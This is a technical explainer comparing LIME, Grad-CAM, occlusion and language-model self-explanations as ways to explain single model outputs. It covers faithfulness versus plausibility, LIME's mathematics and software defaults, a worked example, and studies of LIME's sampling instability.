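# LIME, Grad-CAM and language-model self-explanations: what each one explains and how they compare

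## What it means to explain one output of a model

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a text or a photograph, and returns an output, such as a label. The rules that connect the two come from training rather than being written by a person. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The result is usually too complicated for a person to follow step by step. Explainable AI is the field concerned with making such models intelligible, and much of its work is on the narrow task of finding out why a model produced a particular output from a particular input.

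Three approaches to explaining a single output work quite differently. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one around a single input. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) proposed a heat map that marks the regions of an image supporting a chosen label. Because language models produce text, a user can also ask one to explain its own answer.

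*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses the example review "The movie was boring but visually ok". If a model labels this review negative, the reviewer may want to know why. One possible answer is a list of weighted words, with "boring" counting heavily towards the label and "ok" somewhat against it. For a photograph, the answer could be a heat map, with warm colours over the parts that supported the label. A language model could also write a sentence: "The review is negative because the writer found the film boring and had only faint praise for how it looked."

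### Scores, gradients, feature maps and tokens

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual conversion, softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose the review gets a score of 2.0 for negative and 0.5 for positive. The probability of negative is then e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5), or about 82%. Explanation methods often work on the scores instead, because a class's probability can rise merely because other classes' scores fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If the positive score fell to −1.0, the probability of negative would rise to 95% even though the negative score had not changed.

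The gradient of a class score is the rate at which the score changes when one input number changes slightly. If a pixel has a gradient of 0.2, brightening it by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. A linear model multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its gradients are just its weights, whatever the input. In a deep network the gradients change from one input to the next. Simonyan and colleagues used them as a straight-line approximation to the network in the neighbourhood of one image, and ranked the pixels by the size of their gradients. The neighbourhood can be very small. Imagine a score that rises with an input number *x* until *x* reaches 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 3 the gradient is zero, yet setting *x* to zero would take the score from 1 to 0. (Words are not numbers, so a text model first converts each one into a list of numbers, and gradients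 apply to those.)

A convolutional network is an image model whose layers apply small filters. A filter is a grid of weights that the network slides across the image, multiplying the weights by the pixels underneath at each position and adding up the products. The resulting grid is a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a network with 96 filters of 7 by 7 in its first layer. Each later layer filters the maps from the layer before. Early maps respond to corners and edges, while later ones respond to dog faces or birds' legs. The maps also shrink, so a 224-by-224 image ends up as 256 maps of 6 by 6, in which each cell still corresponds to a region of the image. Fully connected layers then mix all the cells to compute the class scores. This step loses spatial information,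 which is why Selvaraju and colleagues took their heat map from the last convolutional layer.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats. When a user asks for the sentiment of the review, the model produces "negative". If the user then asks why, it generates the explanation by the same process, with the review and the word "negative" now part of the text so far. No separate step inspects the computation behind the first answer and reports on it. The model can also write its reasoning before the answer, which is called a chain of thought.

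### Occlusion, the simplest attribution

The most direct way to find out whether a word mattered is to delete it and run the model again, which is called occlusion. The invented scores below illustrate what this might produce for the review.

| Word removed | Score for "negative" | Influence of the word |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | |
| boring | 0.3 | +1.7 |
| but | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| visually | 2.1 | −0.1 |
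| ok | 2.4 | −0.4 |

The right-hand column is a feature attribution, a set of numbers that measure how much each part of the input influenced one output. A minus sign means that the word lowered the score.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied this idea to real film reviews. They erased a word and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label (the logarithm of the probability the model gave it). Because they used the correct label rather than the model's prediction, a word scored negative if it pushed the model away from the correct label. In the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", "revelatory" scored −0.90, so erasing it removed nine-tenths of the model's error on that sentence, as measured by log-likelihood. "Skip" scored −0.83 in a positive review that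 urged readers to skip work and see the film.

For images, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and when it hid the face but left a ball in view, the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car with lettering on it, the lettering caused the strongest response in the last convolutional layer, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside a network is therefore poor evidence that the output depends on it.

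Occlusion is easy to understand and needs no access to the inside of the model, but it is slow because each part of the input requires another run. Covering each pixel of a 224-by-224 image in turn would take 50,176 runs, whereas one forward and one backward pass through the network give all the gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their heat maps looked very similar to occlusion maps and took orders of magnitude less computation.

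Redundancy is a more serious problem. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a score of 2.0 if a review contains "dull" or "boring", and 0 if it contains neither. In a review with both words, deleting either one leaves the score at 2.0, so occlusion assigns zero to each, although together they account for the whole score. LIME removes several parts at a time, so it can register the effect of removing both words.

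Measuring influence by removal also requires choosing what counts as removal. Deleting a word can leave an unnatural sentence, and covering part of a picture with a grey square adds something new to the picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, since each one fixes, openly or not, what the input is compared with. An influence of +1.7 for "boring" is measured against the same review without that word. Replacing the word with "long" could give a different, equally valid figure.

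### One output, or the whole model

The numbers in the table apply to one review, and "boring" might hardly count in another. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation locally faithful if it matches the model's behaviour near the input. They point out that features that matter across the whole model may be irrelevant to a given case, and that features that matter in one case may be unimportant across the model. A global explanation covers the model in general. Li and colleagues moved in that direction by averaging a word's importance over every test sentence that contained it. "Greatest" averaged 9.46 in a network that processes the sentence in both directions and 0.74 in a plainer recurrent network, so even an average is specific to one model. For images, Simonyan and colleagues produced both a global explanation, an artificial picture built to maximise a class score and so illustrate the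 class as a whole, and a local one, a map for a single photograph.

Explaining a single prediction can still expose a general fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one prediction, the main words in the explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

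All this assumes a model too complicated to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models they can read for serious decisions. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicted re-arrest equally well. Her case is strongest for data like this, in tables with meaningful columns. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for photographs or free text.

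*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which draws useful information from a trained model without necessarily revealing its mechanism. LIME and Grad-CAM produce post-hoc explanations, as does a language model that explains its answer after giving it. Lipton also notes that a very deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to understand than a compact neural network, so a model's type alone doesn't determine how readable it is.

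### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose a crude classifier labels a review negative whenever it contains the word "but", and it labels the review of the boring film negative. The explanation "because the reviewer was bored" is plausible but false. The explanation "because the review contains 'but'" is faithful, though most people would take it for a malfunction. Occlusion shows which explanation is faithful here, because deleting "boring" leaves the label unchanged while deleting "but" flips it.

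Trained models do learn rules like this. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles after adding a white square to the corner of every automobile picture. The network scored 98% on test images with the marker and 63% on images without it. An accurate heat map for this network would centre on the empty-looking corner, while one centred on the wheels would look plausible but mislead the reader. Grad-CAM's heat map peaked inside the square on every marked image, and never did so for a network trained without markers.

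An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a second model built on race could imitate the predictions fairly well. The resulting explanation would be that a person is likely to be arrested because he is black, which misstates what the first model computes. The same problem can arise with any surrogate model, including the small local ones that LIME fits.

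An explanation can also be useful without describing what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would show nothing about how the model reached those answers.

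### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

Nobody can grade an explanation for faithfulness by comparing it with the true explanation, because nobody has the true one. If people knew how the model had reached its output, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges should have no part in grading faithfulness, because they measure plausibility instead. Early work on heat maps relied mostly on such human judgments. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts how researchers developed one gradient method after another and compared the results by eye, preferring the cleaner pictures.

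A planted cue such as Birchfield's white square provides a known correct explanation to check against, but Chaszczewicz cautions that success on such data may not carry over to real data. Other tests are indirect. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes two common ones for highlighted words. Deleting the words should lower the model's confidence in its answer, and keeping only those words should preserve the answer. Both tests give the model incomplete text of a kind it may never have seen in training. They also favour attribution methods that work by deleting words, because the tests do the same.

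An explanation short enough to read can't be perfectly faithful, because it leaves things out. Rudin accepts this, as do Jacovi and Goldberg, but they draw different conclusions. Rudin argues that an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, which is reason enough not to trust it. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, and to decide what degree is sufficient. If users can't tell which 10% of cases are wrong, Rudin's objection holds for any decision where a single error would be serious.

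### Three different questions

Occlusion and LIME estimate which parts of the input affected the model's output. For text, they estimate roughly how much changing a word would change the score. They don't show how the model combined the words or whether a word should have affected the score.

Grad-CAM is meant to show where in an image the evidence for an output lies. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained a map over the cat for "tiger cat" and a map over the dog for "boxer". But knowing that the dog's face mattered doesn't explain how the network used it. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the attention maps, another kind of heat map, look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

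A self-explanation consists of the reasons the model states for its output. It can mention things no heat map can express, such as irony, a general rule or a fact from outside the input, but it may or may not match what determined the answer. Two explanations can have the same format and still answer different questions. Agarwal and colleagues count a language model's own list of the most important words as a self-explanation, and for the film review that list might well include "boring". LIME could return the same word, but it would do so by running the classifier on many altered copies of the review, whereas the language model would produce the word by continuing the text.

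## How LIME explains a prediction

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it for people who need to judge a single prediction, judge a whole model before deploying it, or choose between models. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about the illness to decide whether to act on the prediction.

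Developers usually judge a model as a whole by its accuracy on examples it did not see in training. This measure is misleading if those examples have the same fault as the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the correct label. A model that relied on the numbers would do well in testing and fail on new patients, but an explanation that listed "patient ID" would reveal the problem. Explanations can even be a reason to choose the less accurate of two models. If they show that one recommender system is more accurate because it promotes clickbait, a site that wants to keep its readers may prefer the other.

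The competing models may be of different kinds, such as a neural network and a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. LIME is therefore "model-agnostic", meaning it works with any model that returns a number for an input. Each explanation must be "interpretable", meaning short enough to read, and "local", meaning it only has to match the model's behaviour near the input being explained.

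### From an input to a list of weights

LIME's procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are the distinct words, and in an image they are superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. The model itself may use something quite different, such as the lists of numbers that stand for words in a neural network.
2. Draw random masks. A mask has a one for every part that stays and a zero for every part that goes. For the phrase "not good film", the mask (1, 0, 1) produces "not film".
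3. Run the model on each altered copy of the input and record the output, usually the probability of the class that needs explaining.
4. Give each altered copy a weight, which is higher the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the masks, and allow only a few of its coefficients to differ from zero. Those coefficients are the explanation.

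The linear model in step 5 is the surrogate. A positive coefficient means that keeping the part tends to raise the output, and a negative coefficient means that keeping it tends to lower the output. LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class of interest. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for a photograph to which Google's Inception network gave a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The guitar was acoustic, so the top label was wrong, but the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which showed that the mistake was understandable.

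The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on how long the model takes to run and on the number of altered copies, not on the size of the training set. On a laptop in 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds with 5,000 copies. Explaining a prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes.

### The objective and the kernel

Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an input *x* as the solution of an optimisation problem:

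ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ L(*f*, *g*, π_x) + Ω(*g*) ]

Here *f* is the model and *g* is a candidate surrogate from a family *G* of readable models. L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. The function π_x defines "near" by giving each altered copy its weight. The family *G* could contain decision trees, with depth as the measure of complexity, but Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models throughout. For these they take a weighted squared loss:

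L(*f*, *g*, π_x) = Σ π_x(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. The model receives the copy, *z*, while the surrogate receives only its mask, *z*′. If the two outputs differ by 0.2, a copy with weight 0.9 adds 0.036 to the loss and a copy with weight 0.1 adds 0.004. The surrogate's errors therefore count less on copies that look little like the original.

The weights come from an exponential kernel:

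π_x(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

D is a distance between the original and the copy, and σ is the kernel width. An exact copy has distance zero and weight one. With a small width, the weight falls steeply as more parts are removed, and with a very large width, all copies have almost the same weight.

The paper limits an explanation to *K* parts by setting the complexity term Ω to zero if at most *K* coefficients are nonzero, and to infinity otherwise. Finding the best *K* parts exactly would mean comparing every possible choice, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten words out of 100. Ribeiro and colleagues instead approximate the answer with a procedure they call K-Lasso. The lasso is a form of linear regression that penalizes the total absolute size of the coefficients, which forces many of them to exactly zero. K-Lasso relaxes the penalty until *K* parts have nonzero coefficients,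 then refits those coefficients by ordinary least squares.

A surrogate of this form has limits that more sampling can't remove. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of individual superpixels can't account for the label. A linear surrogate also fits poorly if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. LIME can at least report the quality of the fit, using the surrogate's error on the altered copies.

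### Text, images and tables

According to the documentation of the LIME package, which is the authors' own software, the defaults differ between kinds of data:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part is | a distinct word | a superpixel | the range that holds a column's value |
| To remove it | delete every occurrence | replace it with another colour | draw a value from another range |
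| Altered copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |

The widths for text and images are closer than they look. The text code multiplies its distances by 100, so a width of 25 there equals 0.25 on the image scale (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). The software's kernel divides by twice the squared width, while the formula in the 2016 paper divides by the squared width alone.

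For a text with *d* distinct words, the software picks a number from 1 to *d*, each equally likely, and deletes that many distinct words at random. If it selects "good", it deletes every occurrence of the word. A user whose model depends on word order can switch to a setting that treats each position separately and replaces each removed word with the dummy word "UNKWORDZ". With this setting, "good" can matter in the opening sentence but not in the last one.

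For images, LIME uses an algorithm called quickshift to group pixels by colour and position, typically into 60 to 100 superpixels. It then replaces each superpixel independently with a probability of one half, by default with the superpixel's average colour (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). The 2016 paper used grey instead, and users can also choose a fixed colour such as black. The final picture normally highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

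Tables need a different way to remove a feature, since every patient has an age. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the software divides each numerical column into four ranges with equal shares of the data. For each altered copy, it picks a range at random in every column and draws a value inside it. The mask has a one where the new value falls in the same range as the original. A coefficient therefore applies to a statement such as "age is between 40 and 55", not to age in general, and two patients in the same range on every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Because the software samples each column independently, the copies may include rare combinations, such as a very tall person with a very low weight.

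The software also departs from the paper's K-Lasso by fitting the surrogate with ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. This penalty shrinks coefficients but does not set them to zero, so a separate step selects which parts to keep. If the user wants six parts or fewer, the software adds them one at a time (forward selection). For longer lists, it fits all the parts and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The lasso is still available.

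The default ridge penalty has almost no effect, because its strength is only 1 while the loss is summed over thousands of copies. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on a linear model 100 times with 5,000 copies and the default penalty, and the results matched their theory for a surrogate with no penalty. A penalty of 1,000 pulled the coefficients visibly towards zero. The kernel width matters far more, since a word's coefficient can change sign as the width varies. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

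### What a coefficient measures

As the number of altered copies grows, LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values. For the image version, Garreau and Mardaoui derived an exact formula for these values at any kernel width. It is complicated in general, but at a very large width every copy has the same weight and the formula becomes short:

β_j = 2 (E[*f* | part *j* kept] − E[*f*])

β_j is the coefficient of part *j*, and E stands for the average over all masks. Each part stays in half of the masks, so E[*f*] lies midway between the average output with the part and the average output without it. Twice the difference in the formula is thus the average with the part minus the average without it. Garreau and von Luxburg found a matching result for tables, where the coefficient at large width is the average output when a column's value stays in its range minus the average when it leaves.

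This is why LIME gives weight to redundant words that occlusion misses. In the earlier review containing both "dull" and "boring", either word alone was enough for the full score of 2.0. Over all masks, the score is always 2.0 when "dull" is kept. When "dull" is removed, the score is 2.0 in the half of the masks that keep "boring" and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1.0. The coefficient of "dull" is the difference, 1.0, and the same calculation gives 1.0 for "boring".

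A model that needs several parts together gives the opposite pattern. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise, with black as the replacement colour. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the rest get 0. If the shape spreads over *p* superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(*p*−1) at large width, which is 0.5 for two and 0.25 for three. Occlusion would give each of them 1, because blacking out any part of the shape changes the output to 0. LIME's coefficients also depend on where the superpixel boundaries run. If a few pixels of the shape fall in a neighbouring superpixel, the coefficient of the superpixel containing the rest drops from 1 to about 0.5.

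For a model that is linear in the pixels, the kernel width does not affect LIME's coefficients. The coefficient of a superpixel is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight times the difference between the pixel and its replacement, so it depends heavily on the choice of replacement. By default, LIME replaces each pixel with the average colour of its superpixel, which leaves a uniformly white superpixel unchanged. If a marker like the white square in Birchfield's car pictures formed its own superpixel, LIME would give it a coefficient of zero, however heavily the network relied on it.

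The results for text are similar. Mardaoui and Garreau applied LIME to a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". On a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave these three words clearly higher coefficients than the other words, whose coefficients were close to zero. "Food", which the tree checks first, got the highest. If a model's output is the sum of two simpler models' outputs, its LIME explanation is the sum of their explanations, apart from sampling noise. For a random forest, the explanation is therefore the average of its trees' explanations.

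The large-width formula is a reasonable guide to ordinary use. If each of 100 superpixels has a 50% chance of being removed, about 96% of masks remove between 40 and 60 of them. At the default width of 0.25, a copy missing 40 superpixels has a weight of 0.67, and one missing 60 has a weight of 0.34. Copies that closely resemble the original would have much higher weights, but random sampling almost never produces them, so the images that count as "near the input" are usually missing about half their content.

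Garreau and Mardaoui also found that, for simple, smooth models, LIME ranks superpixels in much the same order as integrated gradients, another attribution method. Integrated gradients averages the model's gradient along a straight path from a reference image to the original, then multiplies it by the change in each pixel. They added up these values within each superpixel to compare the two methods. For a network with one hidden layer, the overlap between the two lists of top five superpixels was 0.99, where 1 means identical lists. For the much deeper InceptionV3, it fell to 0.35, still well above the 0.05 expected from random choice. The gradient calculation took 20 steps along the path, while LIME needed 1,000 model runs. However, integrated gradients doesn't work for a random forest, because the forest's output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero everywhere else.

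### A worked example: "not good film"

Suppose a model returns the probability that a review is positive. It gives 0.1 when the text contains both "not" and "good", 0.9 when it contains "good" without "not", and 0.5 when "good" is absent. The word "film" has no effect. The phrase "not good film" has only eight masks, so we can use them all instead of sampling. The example treats all eight as equally likely, as in the image version, and leaves out the ridge penalty.

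| Words kept | Model's output | Weight at width 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| not good film | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| not good | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| not film | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| good film | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| film | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| (nothing) | 0.5 | 0.0003 |

The weights use the software's kernel. The cosine distance between the full phrase of *d* words and a copy missing *s* of them is 1 − √(1 − *s*/*d*), so the weight depends only on how many words are missing. With one word of three missing, the distance is 0.18 and the weight is exp(−0.18² / (2 × 0.25²)), or about 0.76.

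At infinite width the short formula applies. The average output over all eight rows is 0.5. Over the four rows that contain "not" it is 0.3, so the coefficient of "not" is 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4. The rows with "good" average 0.5, as do the rows with "film", so both of those words get 0. Solving the weighted least-squares problem at other widths gives the rest of this table:

| Kernel width | not | good | film | Surrogate's output for the full phrase | R² |
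|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | −0.62 | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| approaching zero | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |

R² is the share of the weighted variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and the software returns it with every explanation.

The coefficient for "good" varies with the width because the word's effect depends on whether "not" is present. Without "not", adding "good" raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9. With "not", it lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1. These effects cancel over all versions of the phrase, so the average effect of "good" is zero. As the width approaches zero, only the full phrase and the three copies with one word missing still count, and the coefficients become the occlusion values. For "good", this value is −0.4, which is what the word contributes to this exact phrase. A width of 0.25 gives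 −0.22, a weighted average over all versions in which those closer to the full phrase count for more.

All three sets of coefficients describe the same model correctly, each for its own neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey state the general principle that when attribution methods disagree because they perturb the input differently, the disagreement reflects those choices and not the model. A reader needs to know which neighbourhood the coefficients refer to, because someone who sees −0.22 next to "good" could easily conclude that the model treats it as a negative word, when "good" on its own has the opposite effect. None of the three lists shows that "not" reverses the effect of "good", because a linear surrogate has no term for two words acting together.

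A surrogate that fits the model well near the phrase can fit it very badly further away. As the width approaches zero, the surrogate matches the model perfectly on the full phrase and on every copy with one word missing, but it returns 1.3 for the empty text, and a probability can't exceed 1. The infinite-width surrogate returns 0.7 for the empty text, closer to the model's 0.5, but it is off by 0.2 on the phrase that LIME is supposed to explain. At width 0.25, "film" gets a small coefficient because the surrogate can't reproduce the interaction between "not" and "good", and with unequal weights some of the resulting error ends up on a word that the model ignores.

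The coefficients also depend on how the masks are drawn. The text version first chooses how many words to delete, and always deletes at least one, so the full phrase never appears in the sample except in one copy of the original that the software includes. At infinite width and with many samples, the coefficients then become about −0.27 for "not" and +0.13 for both "good" and "film". "Film" gets a positive coefficient because the shortened phrases never contain it with both other words, so it never goes with the low output of 0.1 in them. Mardaoui and Garreau show that, for models built from the presence of particular words, such stray coefficients are roughly inversely proportional to the number of distinct words, so they are a much more serious problem in a three-word phrase than in a long review.

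A part's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average effect over every order in which the parts could be added. Sarpong and Commey describe KernelSHAP, a method for computing Shapley values, as a special case of LIME with a particular kernel and no penalty. They note that LIME's own kernel does not produce Shapley values.

### SP-LIME: choosing which predictions to show

One explanation is not enough to judge a whole model, and few people will read hundreds. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME, which selects a small, varied set of predictions to show with their explanations. The user sets a budget *B*, the number of explanations they are willing to read.

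SP-LIME begins by explaining every prediction in a collection. It puts the absolute values of the coefficients in a table W, with a row for each input and a column for each word. The importance of word *j* is the square root of its column total:

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

A word that helps explain many predictions gets a high importance. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them, and SP-LIME looks for the set of *B* explanations with the highest coverage. Each word counts only once, so a near-duplicate of an explanation already in the set adds almost nothing to the coverage.

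Suppose there are four reviews and every coefficient is 1. The explanations list "boring, plot" for review A, "boring, acting" for review B, "boring" for review C and "late, refund" for review D. "Boring" appears three times, so its importance is √3, about 1.73, while each other word has an importance of 1. With a budget of two reviews, SP-LIME could start with review A, which covers 2.73. Review B would then add 1 for "acting", review C would add nothing and review D would add 2, so SP-LIME picks review D. The user learns from it that the model also responds to complaints about delivery.

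LIME takes this step-by-step shortcut because finding the best possible set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Coverage is submodular, which means that an explanation never adds more coverage to a set than it would add to part of that set. Because of this property, choosing the explanation that adds the most coverage at each step guarantees at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

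By default, the software takes a random sample of 1,000 inputs and returns five explanations. At 5,000 altered copies per input, this requires five million runs of the model. If a fault affects only a few predictions, the words involved get a low importance, so a small set of explanations may well leave it out. Ribeiro and colleagues did not work out a version for images, where a superpixel in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, unlike a word such as "boring", which is the same in every review.

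### Tests on readable models and simulated users

To check whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on models they could read. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews and trained decision trees and sparse logistic regression, a linear classifier that ignores most words. They restricted both kinds of model so that no prediction depended on more than ten words, so they knew which words the model had used for each test review. LIME used 15,000 altered copies of each review and could list up to ten words. On average, it recovered more than 90% of the words the models had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

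Two other methods did worse. One approximated the whole model with a single smooth function and used that function's gradients. It recovered relatively few of the words, probably because one function had to fit the model everywhere. The other, a greedy method, removed the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changed. It did particularly badly on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect.

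The result is good evidence that LIME can find the right words under very favourable conditions. The models were simple, and their inputs were the same words that LIME switches on and off, unlike those of a neural network that reads a sentence in order. Ribeiro and colleagues used three times the software's current default number of copies and tuned the settings by cross-validation. The measure also counts only missed words, so if a tree used four words and LIME listed those four along with six irrelevant ones, the score would be 100%. It also does not check whether the coefficients had the right size or sign.

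Ribeiro and colleagues next simulated users who had to decide whether to trust individual predictions. They labeled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated user of LIME removed the untrustworthy words from the surrogate and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's output changed. This user's judgments matched the correct ones better than those of users with the other methods, on both sets of reviews and for all four types of classifier, including a random forest trained on word vectors. Part of LIME's lead may come from the rules for the simulated users. Users given the greedy method or a random list of words distrusted every prediction whose explanation contained any untrustworthy word, because these lists had no coefficients to show how much the word mattered.

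In the last simulation, a simulated user chose between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, so a model could use it to predict the class. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of both classes and no longer helped. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5, so validation accuracy could not identify the better forest. The simulated user looked at a few explanations, marked any artificial words in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked words.

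Over 800 runs, simulated users picked the better forest more often with LIME explanations of reviews selected by SP-LIME than with any other combination. The advantage over LIME with randomly chosen reviews was largest when users saw only a few explanations, which is the situation SP-LIME was built for. But the simulated users recognised every artificial word and never misread a coefficient. Real people may miss artificial words or misread coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues later ran studies with human participants on newsgroup posts and on photographs of wolves and huskies.

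## Where LIME goes wrong

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) show this in *SAM* with a photograph that an image network labelled "match stick" with probability 0.535. When they changed only the random seed, which determines the draws, LIME's map of the important regions changed too.

### Sampling noise

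Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured this effect on medical data in *S-LIME*. They trained a random forest of 500 trees to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 measurements of each, and it classified about 95% of the test cases correctly. They then had LIME explain one test case 100 times, listing five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied from run to run. Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the case, a fifth of the software's default, so this was a harsher test than ordinary use.

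A LIME coefficient is an estimate from a random sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using four times as many copies halves it. The noise matters most when two features have nearly the same influence. Suppose their true coefficients are 0.10 and 0.09, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The weaker feature will rank higher in about 36% of runs. With 16 times as many copies, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the order is wrong in about 8% of runs.

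S-LIME, the variant that Zhou and colleagues propose, uses this relationship to decide how many copies to draw. Before it adds a feature to the list, it tests whether the best candidate's lead over the runner-up is large enough to survive a fresh sample. If the lead is too small, S-LIME calculates a new sample size and starts again:

*n*′ = *n* × (Z_α / Z_p)²

Here *n* is the current number of copies, Z_p is the test score of the current lead, and Z_α is the score required for the chosen confidence level. If 1,000 copies give a score of 0.84 and the required score is 1.64, S-LIME needs about 3,800 copies.

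Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods over 20 runs each. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two lists share by the number of distinct features across both. Identical lists score 1, and two lists of five with two features in common score 0.25. Besides the tumour case, they explained two predictions of a neural network that detects sepsis from 25 measurements taken over 24 hours. LIME treats the readings as 600 separate features.

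| Prediction | LIME, first feature | S-LIME, first feature | LIME, top five | S-LIME, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, patient 1 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| Sepsis, patient 2 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

For the first patient, two runs of LIME agreed on the most important feature only 37% of the time. S-LIME was far more stable, but it could use up to 10,000 copies for the tumour and 100,000 for each patient, while LIME used 1,000. S-LIME needs a limit because no number of copies can settle the order of two equally important features. A stable list can also be consistently wrong, and Zhou and colleagues themselves doubt that a linear model with a few features is a suitable approximation of the sepsis network.

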